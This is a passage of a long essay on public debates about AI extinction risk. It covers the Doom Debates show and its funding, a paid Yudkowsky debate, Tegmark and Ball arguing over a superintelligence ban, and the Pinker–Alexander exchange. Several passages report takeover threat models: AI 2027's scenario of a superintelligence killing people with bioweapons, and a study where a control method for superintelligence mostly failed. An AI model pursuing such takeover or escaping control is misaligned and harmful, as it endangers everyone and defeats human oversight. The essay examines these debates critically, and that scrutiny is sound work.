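Liron Shapira started *Doom Debates*, a YouTube show and podcast, in mid-2024, and it had released 167 episodes by early June 2026. He is a software entrepreneur who runs a relationship-coaching company, and he has been reading Yudkowsky for about twenty years. Unlike most advocates, who debate when somebody invites them, Shapira invites the guests himself. He also sets the rules, which none of the debaters in Toronto or on the podcasts did.

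### How the show began and what it is for

Other people's podcasts finally prompted Shapira to start Doom Debates, he explained in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), a talk to a group of AI safety video-makers. He kept hearing people such as Andreessen say that AI couldn't doom anyone because it was just math, while the host agreed. By then he had argued with accelerationists on Twitter and debated Hotz a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did. He had also joined PauseAI, a movement that wants a treaty to halt the development of advanced AI, and led chants through a megaphone at its protests. In April 2024 he took the "anti-AI" side on a debate show made by the company Jubilee, though he calls himself a lifelong techno-optimist.

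In the talk, Shapira gave the show two missions, to raise awareness of extinction risk and to improve debate about it. These can conflict, because someone who cared only about good debate wouldn't mind which side gained from it. By August 2026, the second mission had more or less become a means to the first. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira wrote that the aim was to lower "P(Doom)", the probability that AI kills everyone or does something comparably terrible. He looked forward to a time when society expects everyone to have a thoughtful position on the risk, "ideally one that doesn't dismiss it as meaningless or <1% chance".

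Shapira hopes to lower the probability of doom by getting people to raise their estimates of it. In March 2026 he visited a weekly symposium run by the journalist Claire Berlinski, and he wrote that he went to invite her readers to raise their estimates. The plan is coherent, since people who believe in a danger are more likely to act against it, but it means he runs the show with a preferred answer.

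Shapira says he looks for the smartest and best-informed guests, asks why their P(Doom) isn't at least 50%, like his, and tries to change their minds. His guests have included Hanson, Marcus, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt and Keith Duggar, a co-host of Machine Learning Street Talk. When Shapira sees two prominent people arguing about AI on Twitter, he publicly invites them with mock trading cards showing their faces and the word "Invited". He encourages followers to like the posts so that ignoring him becomes awkward. In February 2026, he put the success rate at about 10%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic hadn't answered, and Pinker was on his wish list.

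The skeptics who accept an invitation are probably not typical. They have to enjoy arguing and put up with a show that has "doom" in its name, a word many skeptics consider an insult to their intelligence.

### Who pays and who watches

Viewers had donated more than $250,000 to Doom Debates by 3 September 2026, according to its fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*. One viewer gave $200,000, which is between half and three-quarters of the total, judging by the ranges listed for the other 77 donors. Advertising and subscriptions bring in about $10,000 a year, and the show spends $150,000, mostly on a full-time producer.

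Shapira has taken no income from the show and has promised not to through 2027, so Andreessen's claim that AI safety experts are paid to be doomers doesn't fit him. But the show depends on people who already agree with it. Donors thank Shapira in their comments for getting the word out about a crisis, and they might be disappointed if a guest persuaded him to lower his estimate of the probability of doom to 2%.

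The fundraising page also reports over 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing a month, or about 28 people watching at any moment, and over 10,000 podcast downloads. It estimates that the Dwarkesh Podcast has about 25 times as much listening and viewing. In February, Shapira said the channel had 150,000 subscribers, but that is hard to reconcile with advertising income of $400 a month, so the hours are a safer guide. By its own account, the show reaches a small and devoted audience. In the talk, Shapira said it was at about 1% of where it needs to be.

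Michaël Trazzi, a fellow podcaster sympathetic to the show, raised an early worry on the fundraising page. He wrote that a confrontation between "doomers" and "non doomers" could make the movement look like an "apocalyptic cult" when it should look like a technical field. He was considering a donation at the time, and decided to make one after watching more episodes. His worry was about the show's presentation rather than anyone's open-mindedness. Shapira has since added a theme song in which robots sing "What's your P(Doom)?"

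### A host who takes a side

*Doom Debates* does badly on the test of who controls the format. Shapira picks the guests and the question, and his team spends about twelve hours editing a typical episode. He also usually argues one side himself, which raises questions about his impartiality as a moderator. In his reaction episodes, he answers recordings of people who aren't there. One episode's show notes include an appeal to support PauseAI and MIRI, which are on his side of the debate.

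In his defense, Shapira hides none of this. A skeptic who goes on the show knows better what to expect than a guest whose host keeps his opinions to himself. But only the skeptic gives up control, so an appearance on *Doom Debates* is better evidence of the guest's openness than of Shapira's.

Shapira does better at knowing what his opponents think. To prepare for the economist Noah Smith, he listened to thousands of words of Smith's blog posts and made an outline with quotations he could ask about. According to the notes for another Doom Debates episode, he passed an Ideological Turing Test during an argument with a guest called Steven Balik, meaning that he described his opponent's view well enough for the opponent to accept it. He is also frank about his own camp. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, he said that people who expect doom disagree about the reasons, as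 do people who don't expect it, and that both sides were having trouble giving a consistent explanation.

The show has been less systematic about changes of mind. It had been asking people to defend their probabilities for two years when, in 2026, a viewer suggested on the fundraising page ending every debate by having each side say exactly what evidence would change its mind, then publishing the answers and returning to them later. Shapira called it a good idea and said he would try it on some guests. When Smith returned in March 2026, the episode's title announced that his P(Doom) had gone up tenfold. The debate may have had little to do with the increase, since much else had happened in AI since his first visit. Another episode that month promised that Shapira would update his own views too.

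### The $10,000 debate

In May 2026 Shapira hosted a debate on his channel between Yudkowsky and a critic known only by the username 47fucb4r8c69323, or 47F for short. According to Shapira, 47F paid Yudkowsky $10,000 for the "raw, uncut" public debate. The show presented him as an anonymous AI director. Yudkowsky thinks the word "doom" is harmful and didn't want to appear under the show's name, so for this debate it was called just Liron's channel.

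47F opened by declaring that he forfeited and the debate was over. He then spent most of the next hour on two complaints.

The first was that Yudkowsky's rhetoric, above all the phrase "everyone dies", could incite unstable people to attack AI researchers and their families. Yudkowsky condemned such violence more than once, but said the chance of extinction was too high for him to keep quiet.

Both men could be right, because a true warning can be worth giving even if it sets off a violent person. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger will think the case for speaking is overwhelming, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see only the threat to researchers. The argument about speech therefore depends mostly on the argument about extinction, which 47F had declined to have. Mitchell's complaint in Toronto about distraction had the same weakness.

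Part of 47F's complaint still holds, though. An advocate who is sure of the danger can choose words that make it plain that attacking researchers is both wrong and useless. Yudkowsky had recently published a LessWrong post called "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", and the title contains the practical argument that hurting one researcher can't stop the companies because only law can.

The second dispute was about how well anyone understands large language models. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has extracted the algorithms that make the models intelligent. 47F said that he misunderstood how text modeling works. They were probably using "understand" in two senses. Engineers know every arithmetic operation a model performs, and they wrote the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model gets good at predicting text. But they didn't choose those numbers, and they can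 know how to multiply them without knowing what method the model has learned for, say, planning a lie or proving a theorem. Researchers have worked out some small pieces of such methods.

Yudkowsky's sense is the one that matters for safety, because a developer who could read a model's methods could check its aims without having to trust its behavior. But his point shows only that nobody can rule out dangerous aims, not that models have them.

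47F also argued that the future is too unpredictable for Yudkowsky to be so confident. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a lottery, where nobody can predict the winning number but anyone can be very confident that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, he argued, he may not know what a superintelligence will want but can still be confident that it won't want a world with people in it. This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty always favors caution about predictions. But the odds in a lottery are known and every ticket has the same chance, whereas developers train AI systems on human writing and try to steer them towards decent behavior. Wolfram had asked Yudkowsky to demonstrate that the result resembles a random draw.

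### What the audience made of it

When Shapira released the debate, he admitted that it "may not be the highest quality debate I've ever hosted", but hoped it would at least bring the subject more attention. That is a reasonable hope for a campaigner, and it shows that he fell back on his mission of raising awareness when his mission of hosting good debates had failed.

A few days later, Shapira (2026) went through the response in a livestream with his producer, Ori Nagel. The section on YouTube comments is titled "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", and another refers to Shapira's "Jerry Springer Moment", after the American talk-show host whose guests used to fight on air. Viewers wanted to know why Yudkowsky had worn a steampunk costume. Nagel said the debate had gone "seriously viral", and Shapira said it felt good and he wanted people to think of his channel as "the place for Yud". The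 debate had about 15,000 views by then, roughly three times what Shapira had reported for a typical episode a year or so earlier, but far fewer than Yudkowsky's debate with Hotz.

Yudkowsky said he was willing to debate someone else. On 22 May, Shapira told viewers that anyone could have a full episode for $10,000, the "same rules as Eliezer". He said he and Nagel had talked about crowdfunding the fee to get Yudkowsky back because "it's good content for us". Nagel joked that they would just need "a sacrificial lamb to debate him", which is awkward for anyone who wants to present these debates as a way to find and correct mistakes.

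### What does a paid debate signal?

A fee makes Yudkowsky's willingness to appear weaker evidence of openness. He debated Hanson for two months without pay, giving up time he could have spent on other things, but a $10,000 fee might persuade even a closed group to debate its critics.

The fee took away Yudkowsky's choice of critics. Hosts usually choose critics for their fame or expertise, and an advocate can turn down those who look hard to beat. Anyone who can pay a posted price can take part, including people no podcast would book. Yudkowsky also agreed to an uncut recording. These are real concessions, but they would be worth more if money were a better guide to who has good objections. A rich person with a grievance can afford a debate that a graduate student with a strong technical argument probably can't.

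By paying $10,000 for the debate, 47F showed that he meant what he said. But he thought Yudkowsky's message was dangerous, and the debate gave it another 15,000 views. He may have decided that the message was spreading anyway and that someone had to challenge Yudkowsky directly. His anonymity makes sense if he feared violence, but it also kept viewers from checking whether he ran an AI lab or judging his claims about language models by his record.

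### Three claims at LessOnline

A month later, on 6 June, Shapira faced a crowd at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley that draws many LessWrong readers. *Doom Debates* was also one of its sponsors. He borrowed the format from Jubilee's *Surrounded*, in which one person argues with a circle of opponents in turn. As Shapira laid it out, his case for extinction had three steps:

- "Godlike" superintelligence is coming soon.
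- Humans won't manage to align the first ones.
- Even if they do, a world with many such systems will settle into a state that is lethal to people.

Each claim got fifteen minutes. Challengers lined up, and everyone in the audience had a flag. When half the audience had raised their flags, Nagel sent the challenger away and called the next one.

The first challenger, Igor, said he would steelman the claim that superintelligence isn't coming soon. He argued that progress in AI has required exponentially more electricity, so a godlike system might need more than the Earth can supply. He also argued that intelligence may be more like the smoothness of a polished ball than like power. If humans are already close to perfectly smooth, there isn't much room to improve.

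Shapira answered the first argument. He said that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so intelligence needn't take much power, and that machines will get more efficient, just as solar panels have overtaken leaves at capturing sunlight. Igor asked how soon, and guessed that it wouldn't happen until 2032. Shapira happily conceded that it might take that long, which he still counted as soon. The flags went up before anyone had answered the argument about the polished ball. That argument was the more interesting of the two, because if it is right, there will never be a godlike intelligence to worry about.

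The second challenger, Federico, asked how the success of *Doom Debates* affects the probability of doom. He suggested that if warnings work, researchers will pay more attention to safety and progress will slow down. Shapira answered that humanity is "generally insane" and that Federico was assuming his conclusion by supposing that sanity would take over. But the show makes a similar argument to donors, telling them that it lowers P(Doom) by making more people take the risk seriously. Shapira can hold both views if he thinks the effect is real but too small so far, and it would have been useful to hear how large he thinks it is before the audience moved on.

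A third challenger asked what "soon" and "godlike" meant. Shapira said "soon" meant within ten years, though he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". He used "godlike" to mean something that would surprise us as much as the civilization of 2046 would surprise a person from the year zero. The challenger expected physical limits on building data centers to prevent that within ten years, but was less sure about twenty. Shapira said they could agree that it would probably happen within twenty, and the challenger had to correct him, saying "I would just say I'm uncertain." Hotz had done the same to Yudkowsky. A separate moderator could have caught Shapira's mistake.

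### Can a stand-in replace a skeptic?

Igor's offer to steelman suggests that he held the view he was defending weakly or not at all, and this affected how he defended it. Someone who thought superintelligence was remote would be unlikely to have offered 2032, six years away, as an objection. Mitchell could have spent the whole fifteen minutes arguing that superintelligence is remote, and would have been annoyed when Shapira changed the subject.

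Stand-ins are still useful. Lawyers rehearse against colleagues who play the other side, and the polished ball was a good argument regardless of who believed it. An advocate who gets a yes from one invitation in ten will also find it much easier to recruit clever friends. But rehearsing the arguments doesn't test trust. In Nguyen's terms, members of an echo chamber can recite outsiders' objections to one another without ever finding out whether they could believe an outsider.

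The flags had a similar limit. They kept the debates moving and took some control away from Shapira, but the audience could vote off only the challenger. People would raise their flags whether an objection bored them or made them uncomfortable.

### Tegmark and Ball on banning superintelligence

The show is at its best when Shapira has two guests debate each other. On 21 November 2025, Doom Debates published a debate between Tegmark and Dean Ball. As an adviser in the Trump White House, Ball had helped write America's AI Action Plan, the government's main statement of AI strategy, so he knew from the inside how policy gets made. They debated whether to adopt the October proposal from Tegmark's institute to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

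According to the Doom Debates transcript, Ball began with how a ban would be worded, since it would need a law that defined superintelligence. He expected that by about 2030 an AI might have solved the great open problems in mathematics and outperformed every lawyer and programmer without threatening anybody, yet many definitions of superintelligence would forbid it. He also argued that nobody can learn whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and Ball thought this monopoly might itself be dangerous.

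Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and require a company to show independent experts that its system is unlikely to cause them. Drug regulators already work this way. His example was thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but most of the roughly 10,000 victims were born in other countries. The American regulator had refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

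Ball thought a regulator for something as general as AI would never limit itself to preventing catastrophes. He expected unions, professions and companies with something to lose to push it to block useful systems because those systems threatened jobs. Tegmark said he "totally" agreed that this could happen, and would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the US government.

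Ball conceded about as much. He prefers to let courts deal with harm after it occurs, as they do with most new technology. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone was dead. Ball agreed that lawsuits would not help then, or in a pandemic whose damages would bankrupt any firm, and that such extreme risks are a classic reason for public policy to go further. For the extreme risks he considered foreseeable, he preferred to regulate physical bottlenecks, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He also said that he might have supported a call for guarantees based on testing, depending on the details, but that the word "ban" had put him off.

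By the end they were arguing about licensing, and Ball pointed out in his closing that Tegmark had hardly defended the ban. Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague, because campaigners first build agreement that something must stop and lawyers work out the definitions later. As he acknowledged, this means the signers weren't all asking for the same thing, though it may be how laws come about.

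Ball and Tegmark also found a crux of their disagreement. Ball argued that every general-purpose technology helps to improve itself (people use iron to make better iron, and computers to design better computers) and that none has ever set off runaway improvement. Tegmark answered that people were always part of those loops and set their pace. Without them, he said, the process could accelerate like a nuclear chain reaction, in which one splitting atom sets off two, then four, then eight. This is the old argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in a form that a policymaker can use. Ball's view becomes harder to defend as AI systems do more of the work without people.

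### The trouble with asking for a number

Partway through, Shapira helpfully suggested that the two might be closer on policy than they sounded, and that their real disagreement was about what would happen without new rules. He then asked for each man's P(Doom). Ball said about 0.01%. Tegmark said over 90%, citing a paper he wrote with three students in which a popular method for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

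The two numbers differ by a factor of 9,000, but they don't measure the same thing. Ball was talking about AI systems that take over the world and kill large numbers of people, while Tegmark meant humans losing control. Ball also described his own nightmare, a society in which a few people own the decisive technology, some others live off legal privileges, and most have very little power over their lives. He called this "very likely" and thought licensing would make it more likely. If it were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Tegmark had asked whether "a permanent 1984" counted as doom, but Ball never addressed the question.

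Nathan Labenz rebroadcast the debate on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode titled *Superintelligence*. In the introduction, he reported that Ball had since written on Twitter that he made up his 0.01% answer to Doom Debates' signature question on the spot, because he doesn't consider the concept serious.

Labenz, a listener on the advocates' side, had signed the statement but told his audience that Ball had made many strong points. He still said that no argument he could think of would make him put the risk below 1%, given what the pioneers of deep learning were saying. But he disliked the idea of a drug-style regulator for AI, since he thinks patients should have the right to try unapproved medicines. He took advocates' repeated use of that comparison as support for Ball's view that the petition would be hard to turn into workable policy. He also admitted that if America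 alone banned superintelligence, it would run a competitive risk he couldn't dismiss.

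## Scott Alexander's challenge to Steven Pinker, 2026

Shapira wanted the psychologist Steven Pinker as a guest, but Scott Alexander was the one who got an answer from him. On 20 September 2026, Alexander offered on Twitter to debate Pinker about AI "anywhere, anytime", with money at stake. Pinker declined six days later. They argued in writing instead, with an open letter from each and a very long essay that Pinker published in November.

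Pinker is a Harvard professor who writes bestsellers about language, violence and human progress. He was already skeptical of AI doom scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. AI risk advocates can't easily dismiss him as an outsider, because he shares their enthusiasm for rationality and has argued with people in their circle for years.

### The exchange with Aaronson in 2022

In June 2022 Alexander argued with Gary Marcus about whether language models would keep getting smarter as companies made them bigger. The argument spread to an email thread that included Pinker and Scott Aaronson, who was about to join OpenAI. Pinker wrote an essay and asked whether "either of the Scotts" would publish it. Aaronson (2022) posted the essay, his own response and Pinker's answer together in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Steven Pinker's website (2022) listed the post among his news on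 27 June.

Pinker thought the idea of general intelligence was useless for understanding machines. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets", each good at its own job, and no superintelligence, since nobody needs the best self-driving system to be a good babysitter too.

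He also doubted that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, worked anything like a human mind. It had trained on half a trillion words, which he estimated at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in three years. He wrote that larger models would "perhaps" stop making the silly mistakes Marcus had collected, "though I doubt it," and that even if they did, it wouldn't show that they were approaching general intelligence.

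Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster. With sped-up copies of other geniuses as well, ordinary people would have little intellectual work left to do. He argued that if the brain is a kind of computer, such a machine is possible in principle, so whether anyone could build it is a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

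Pinker answered that speed doesn't help much with a search that grows exponentially. If writing down a theory takes *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ possible theories of that length. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can handle theories only ten bits longer in the same time. Choosing which theories to check matters more than checking them quickly. He added that science also depends on particle accelerators and clinical trials, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

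In the comments, Aaronson accused Pinker of a "switcheroo", saying the imaginary machine was already as good as Einstein at looking in the right place before Aaronson sped it up. That seems correct, and it refutes the arithmetic. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, though the need for experiments limits how fast a machine can do physics more than how fast it can write software or argue with people.

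A month later, Aaronson continued the debate in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where he passed on an objection from his friend Sarah Constantin, who had noticed that Pinker defends the psychologists' concept of *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and *g* is the statistical factor that summarizes this tendency. Constantin asked why the scale couldn't continue past the smartest human if *g* measures something real in humans.

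Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among people but doesn't explain how thinking works. He compared it to the overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, he said, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or imply that a superathlete is on the way. He likened "superintelligence" to Superman's "superpower", which everybody can imagine and would recognize but which still doesn't exist.

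Aaronson noticed that this was a different position from the one he thought he had been arguing against. He had understood Pinker to mean that the concept made no sense. Now Pinker seemed to be granting that people would know a superintelligence if they saw one, and denying that one could physically exist. Aaronson thought the denial was hard to defend, because evolution had to fit the human brain through the birth canal and run it on very little energy, and it is unlikely to have hit the physical limit under those conditions. He also imagined a skeptic in the 19th century who finds it absurd that one device could play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. The computer is a mechanism, as Pinker says intelligence must be, and it is also general. (Pinker might have answered that people had to write a separate program for each of those jobs.)

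Pinker eventually fell back on the more practical argument that many possible things never get built because they are difficult and not worth the trouble, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. Aaronson thought much of this depended on the timescale. In a few thousand words, and without an audience vote, the two had moved from debating whether superintelligence means anything to debating when, and whether, anyone will bother to build it.

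Pinker and Aaronson also admitted mistakes. Pinker wrote that the new models had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do, and that he would have expected self-driving cars to surpass human drivers years earlier. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which Aaronson said he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had once thought it stupid to expect intelligence to emerge just because computers got faster.

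Some LessWrong readers were disappointed in Pinker. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the forum's copy of the first exchange, one reader who loved Pinker's books was sad that he had debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another said his remark that people imagine intelligent tools developing an "alpha-male lust for domination" showed he hadn't understood the other side's argument. This complaint is fair, since instrumental convergence doesn't require a machine to lust after anything. But one commenter asked whether these ideas were central to AI or only to LessWrong's version of it, and another asked the critics to quote a specific mistake. Someone also recalled that Stuart Russell had explained the idea to Pinker on a podcast. If so, Pinker had heard the argument but wasn't convinced by it.

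### From compliments to a challenge

Pinker and Alexander used to speak well of each other. When *The New York Times* wrote about Alexander, Pinker (2021) said in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced* that Alexander's essays were better than 99% of mainstream opinion pieces. In an older essay, "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out" (excerpted in *Steven Pinker*, an online page of quotations), Alexander had defended Pinker to readers who had lost all respect for him over "all that stupid stuff about AI". Alexander replied that respect was irrelevant. He described Pinker as a source of arguments to evaluate, who was doing readers a service if some of those arguments were new, even if half were false.

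Pinker's view of AI changed little at first after ChatGPT appeared. In the interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), he called artificial general intelligence "incoherent" and said that machines would probably always exceed people at some challenges and not at others. His tone got sharper. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted him as saying that discussions of AI as an existential threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI. He accused the people who have them of a "bad epistemic habit" of starting from a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another, and said they shared this habit, and some members, with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements.

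The worry about long chains of reasoning is reasonable. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But a 33% chance of extinction would be an emergency, so Pinker needs the steps to be much less likely than 80%, and he has to show this one step at a time.

By September 2026 Alexander had lost patience with Pinker's social media posts. He wrote that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous", and that the next step was to defend this in public against someone who would push back. In a second post the same day, he accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that advocates fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker denied ever calling him names. They may disagree because Alexander was counting posts that Pinker shared but didn't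 write, though that difference may matter little to the person being criticized.

An audience was to vote on the debate, and the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000. Whoever put up the larger sum (presumably Alexander, who proposed the bet) would need a five-in-six chance of winning to break even on average.

### Pinker's refusal

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in *Quillette* on 26 September, Pinker (2026) chose to "delope", an old term for firing one's dueling pistol into the ground. He wrote that he believed in defending ideas against criticism, but that formal debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward put-downs and appeal to the psychology of dominance, and that the result depends on who happens to buy a ticket. He suggested that if he and Alexander were going to bet,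 it should be on predictions that somebody could check.

All of these complaints apply to the 2023 vote in Toronto. Pinker knew the problem from experience, because the one formal debate he had done was in the same Munk series, with the writer Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. He said it wasn't edifying, and that Gladwell had opened by calling his hair effeminate. (He also mentioned that his side won.)

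A bet on checkable predictions wouldn't have been new for Alexander, who by June 2022 had already bet with Marcus on what AI would be able to do by 2030. Aaronson was struck that their probabilities were much closer than their rhetoric. But a bet is useful to an argument only if it settles a point the disagreement depends on. Pinker had said in advance that larger models might stop making silly mistakes, and that this still wouldn't show they were nearing general intelligence. He could therefore have lost a bet on such mistakes without giving up anything important. The extinction thesis is even less suited to a bet, because no one would be alive to collect if it proved true.

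Pinker's letter was friendlier than Alexander's challenge. He apologized for any offense, called Alexander brilliant, and said they agreed on almost everything. But he stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns people into them. He also insisted that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person. That distinction is fair for the paperclip scenario, but it fits less well with his 2023 remarks about the advocates' bad habits and overlapping membership, which were about the people.

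Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report based on coverage by the technology site The Decoder. This correction went against Pinker's conclusion, whereas Yudkowsky's admission that he had underestimated the speed of progress supported his own.

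Pinker didn't change his conclusion, but he named quite different dangers. In 2022 he worried about systems that put people out of work, sort them unfairly or trick them, and he expected societies to handle each problem with its own mix of policies and patches, as they do with falls, fires and drownings. In 2026 the risks he took seriously were bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He proposed careful safety engineering, independent oversight, legal liability and human control. He still thinks talk of doomsday gets in the way of dealing with these dangers, but his list is now much closer to what many advocates work on.

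### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied with his own open letter on 6 October. He promised to address Pinker's four arguments first and impugn his honor afterwards.

Pinker opened with the argument he had made to Aaronson. He said that doomers treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine, whereas any real system is good at some problems, bad at others, and limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander quoted this in full and replied that his argument didn't depend on such a view of intelligence. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the models will eventually surpass humans.

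This doesn't quite follow, because a series can rise forever without reaching a given level, as ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on never reach 1. Alexander granted that progress must level off eventually, but argued that nobody has a good reason to expect it to do so just below human ability rather than far above it. He has no proof that machines will reach human ability and no date for when they might, but his argument puts some burden of proof on a skeptic who is confident that they won't.

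Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker had doubted that such systems would get much smarter. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether later models would still fail at problems like adding one trophy to two others on a table, which GPT-4 went on to handle easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander replied with a graph of progress since then. He also cited OpenAI's claim that an unreleased model had recently solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluids, but he treated the claim as settled.

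The record is embarrassing for Pinker, and Alexander was right about the trophies. But Alexander overstated his case when he said that at each stage Pinker had seemed to find it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. In a 2022 essay, Pinker predicted better and better gadgets but denied that they would add up to something general. The evidence has gone against that denial too, though less clearly. In the same essay he observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs except as a stunt, and a few years later a single chatbot was doing both for millions of people.

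Alexander also used evidence from Pinker's own field, psychology, against him, as Constantin had. Psychologists have found a factor resembling *g* in rats, and other researchers have found something similar across primates and extended the finding to birds. Among AI models, he wrote, the best translators also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either. Pinker had already answered this sort of evidence with his pentathlon example, arguing that abilities can rise together without being one thing.

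Who is right about that may not matter much to the question of danger. A machine that was better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion would be just as hard to stop if it used three unrelated mechanisms as if it used a single faculty. Pinker's view counts against the idea of an all-knowing machine that can solve any problem by thinking, which some popular accounts of superintelligence come close to. But Alexander's series of GPTs is evidence only that machines can become very capable, and he would still have to show that they would harm anyone.

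Pinker's case on that question goes beyond his remark about alpha males. In 2022 he argued that intelligence means balancing several goals at once, so a machine that pursues one crude goal like "cure cancer" and ignores the side effects is a poor picture of an intelligent one. An advocate could reply that having many goals doesn't help people unless their survival is one of those goals and is given enough weight. Engineers would have to build that in, which is roughly what Pinker means by safety engineering, so he and the advocate disagree largely about how hard that is to do.

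### Pinker's essay in November

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which *Quillette* listed as a 52-minute read, compared with eight minutes for his letter. He took the title from a song about nuclear war and headed the first part "Really? Really?", the words Alexander had imagined using when heckling him on stage.

Pinker began with "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander helped write. In its darker ending, a superintelligence cures most diseases and makes everyone rich, then decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker noted that 2027, which its authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. The mockery was good but slightly unfair, because 2027 was the year they thought AI was most likely to become superhuman, and the passage he had just quoted puts the killing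 in mid-2030. He did mention that their median estimates were later.

Pinker also criticized Alexander's probability estimates. He reported that Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at one in five in one essay and one in three in another, making it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican nomination. The higher figure dates from 2023 and the lower from June 2026, so Alexander seems to have become somewhat less pessimistic during three years of rapid progress in AI. An admirer could call that a recorded change of mind. Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) praised in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

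Hollis Robbins wrote her satirical review in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and awarded points to each man, deducting half a point from Pinker for taking fifty pages to say that intelligence is a mechanism. She sensibly observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. In her reading, they disagree only about what kind of thing AI is. She leaves out one policy difference, which is that Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, but the two still agree on a lot.

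### What the challenge says about open-mindedness

Alexander's own letter makes it very hard to argue that his offer to debate Pinker anywhere shows that AI risk advocates welcome criticism. In it, he agreed with Pinker about live debates and wrote that he "didn't propose a debate in order to seek truth". He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage and watch him squirm. Alexander had once told his readers that respecting Pinker was beside the point.

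Alexander was partly joking in the letter, which also has podcasters hiring the team from the film *Inception* to plant the idea of a debate in Pinker's dreams, so it shouldn't be read as a confession. But though the duel is a joke, the motive behind it matches what he had said seriously on Twitter, where he told Pinker to come and defend himself. When the question of rationalist values came up there, he said he didn't think public debating was one and that he had never done it before. He was demanding an open mind from Pinker, not claiming that the challenge displayed his own.

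Demanding that a critic defend what he has said can be reasonable, but people who do this have usually already decided that they are right. A closed group would be at least as keen as an open one to expose a famous opponent in public. The bet also suggests that the challenger had made up his mind, since someone who risks five dollars to win one on an audience's vote expects to change other people's minds. The challenge is therefore almost no evidence of openness, but it isn't evidence of a closed mind either, since open-minded people also lose their tempers.

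After Pinker refused to debate, Alexander answered his arguments in order ("out of obligation", he said) rather than just announcing that Pinker was afraid to face him. He quoted the first argument at length, so readers could check whether his answer dodged it, and linked to Pinker's letter. People hope debates will produce this kind of engagement, but here it happened because Pinker refused to debate. Alexander conceded very little, though, and summarized Pinker's past views in a way Pinker wouldn't have accepted. Pinker's portrayal of the other side's views, with its all-knowing machines and alpha males, was no better.

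### Does a public intellectual owe a debate?

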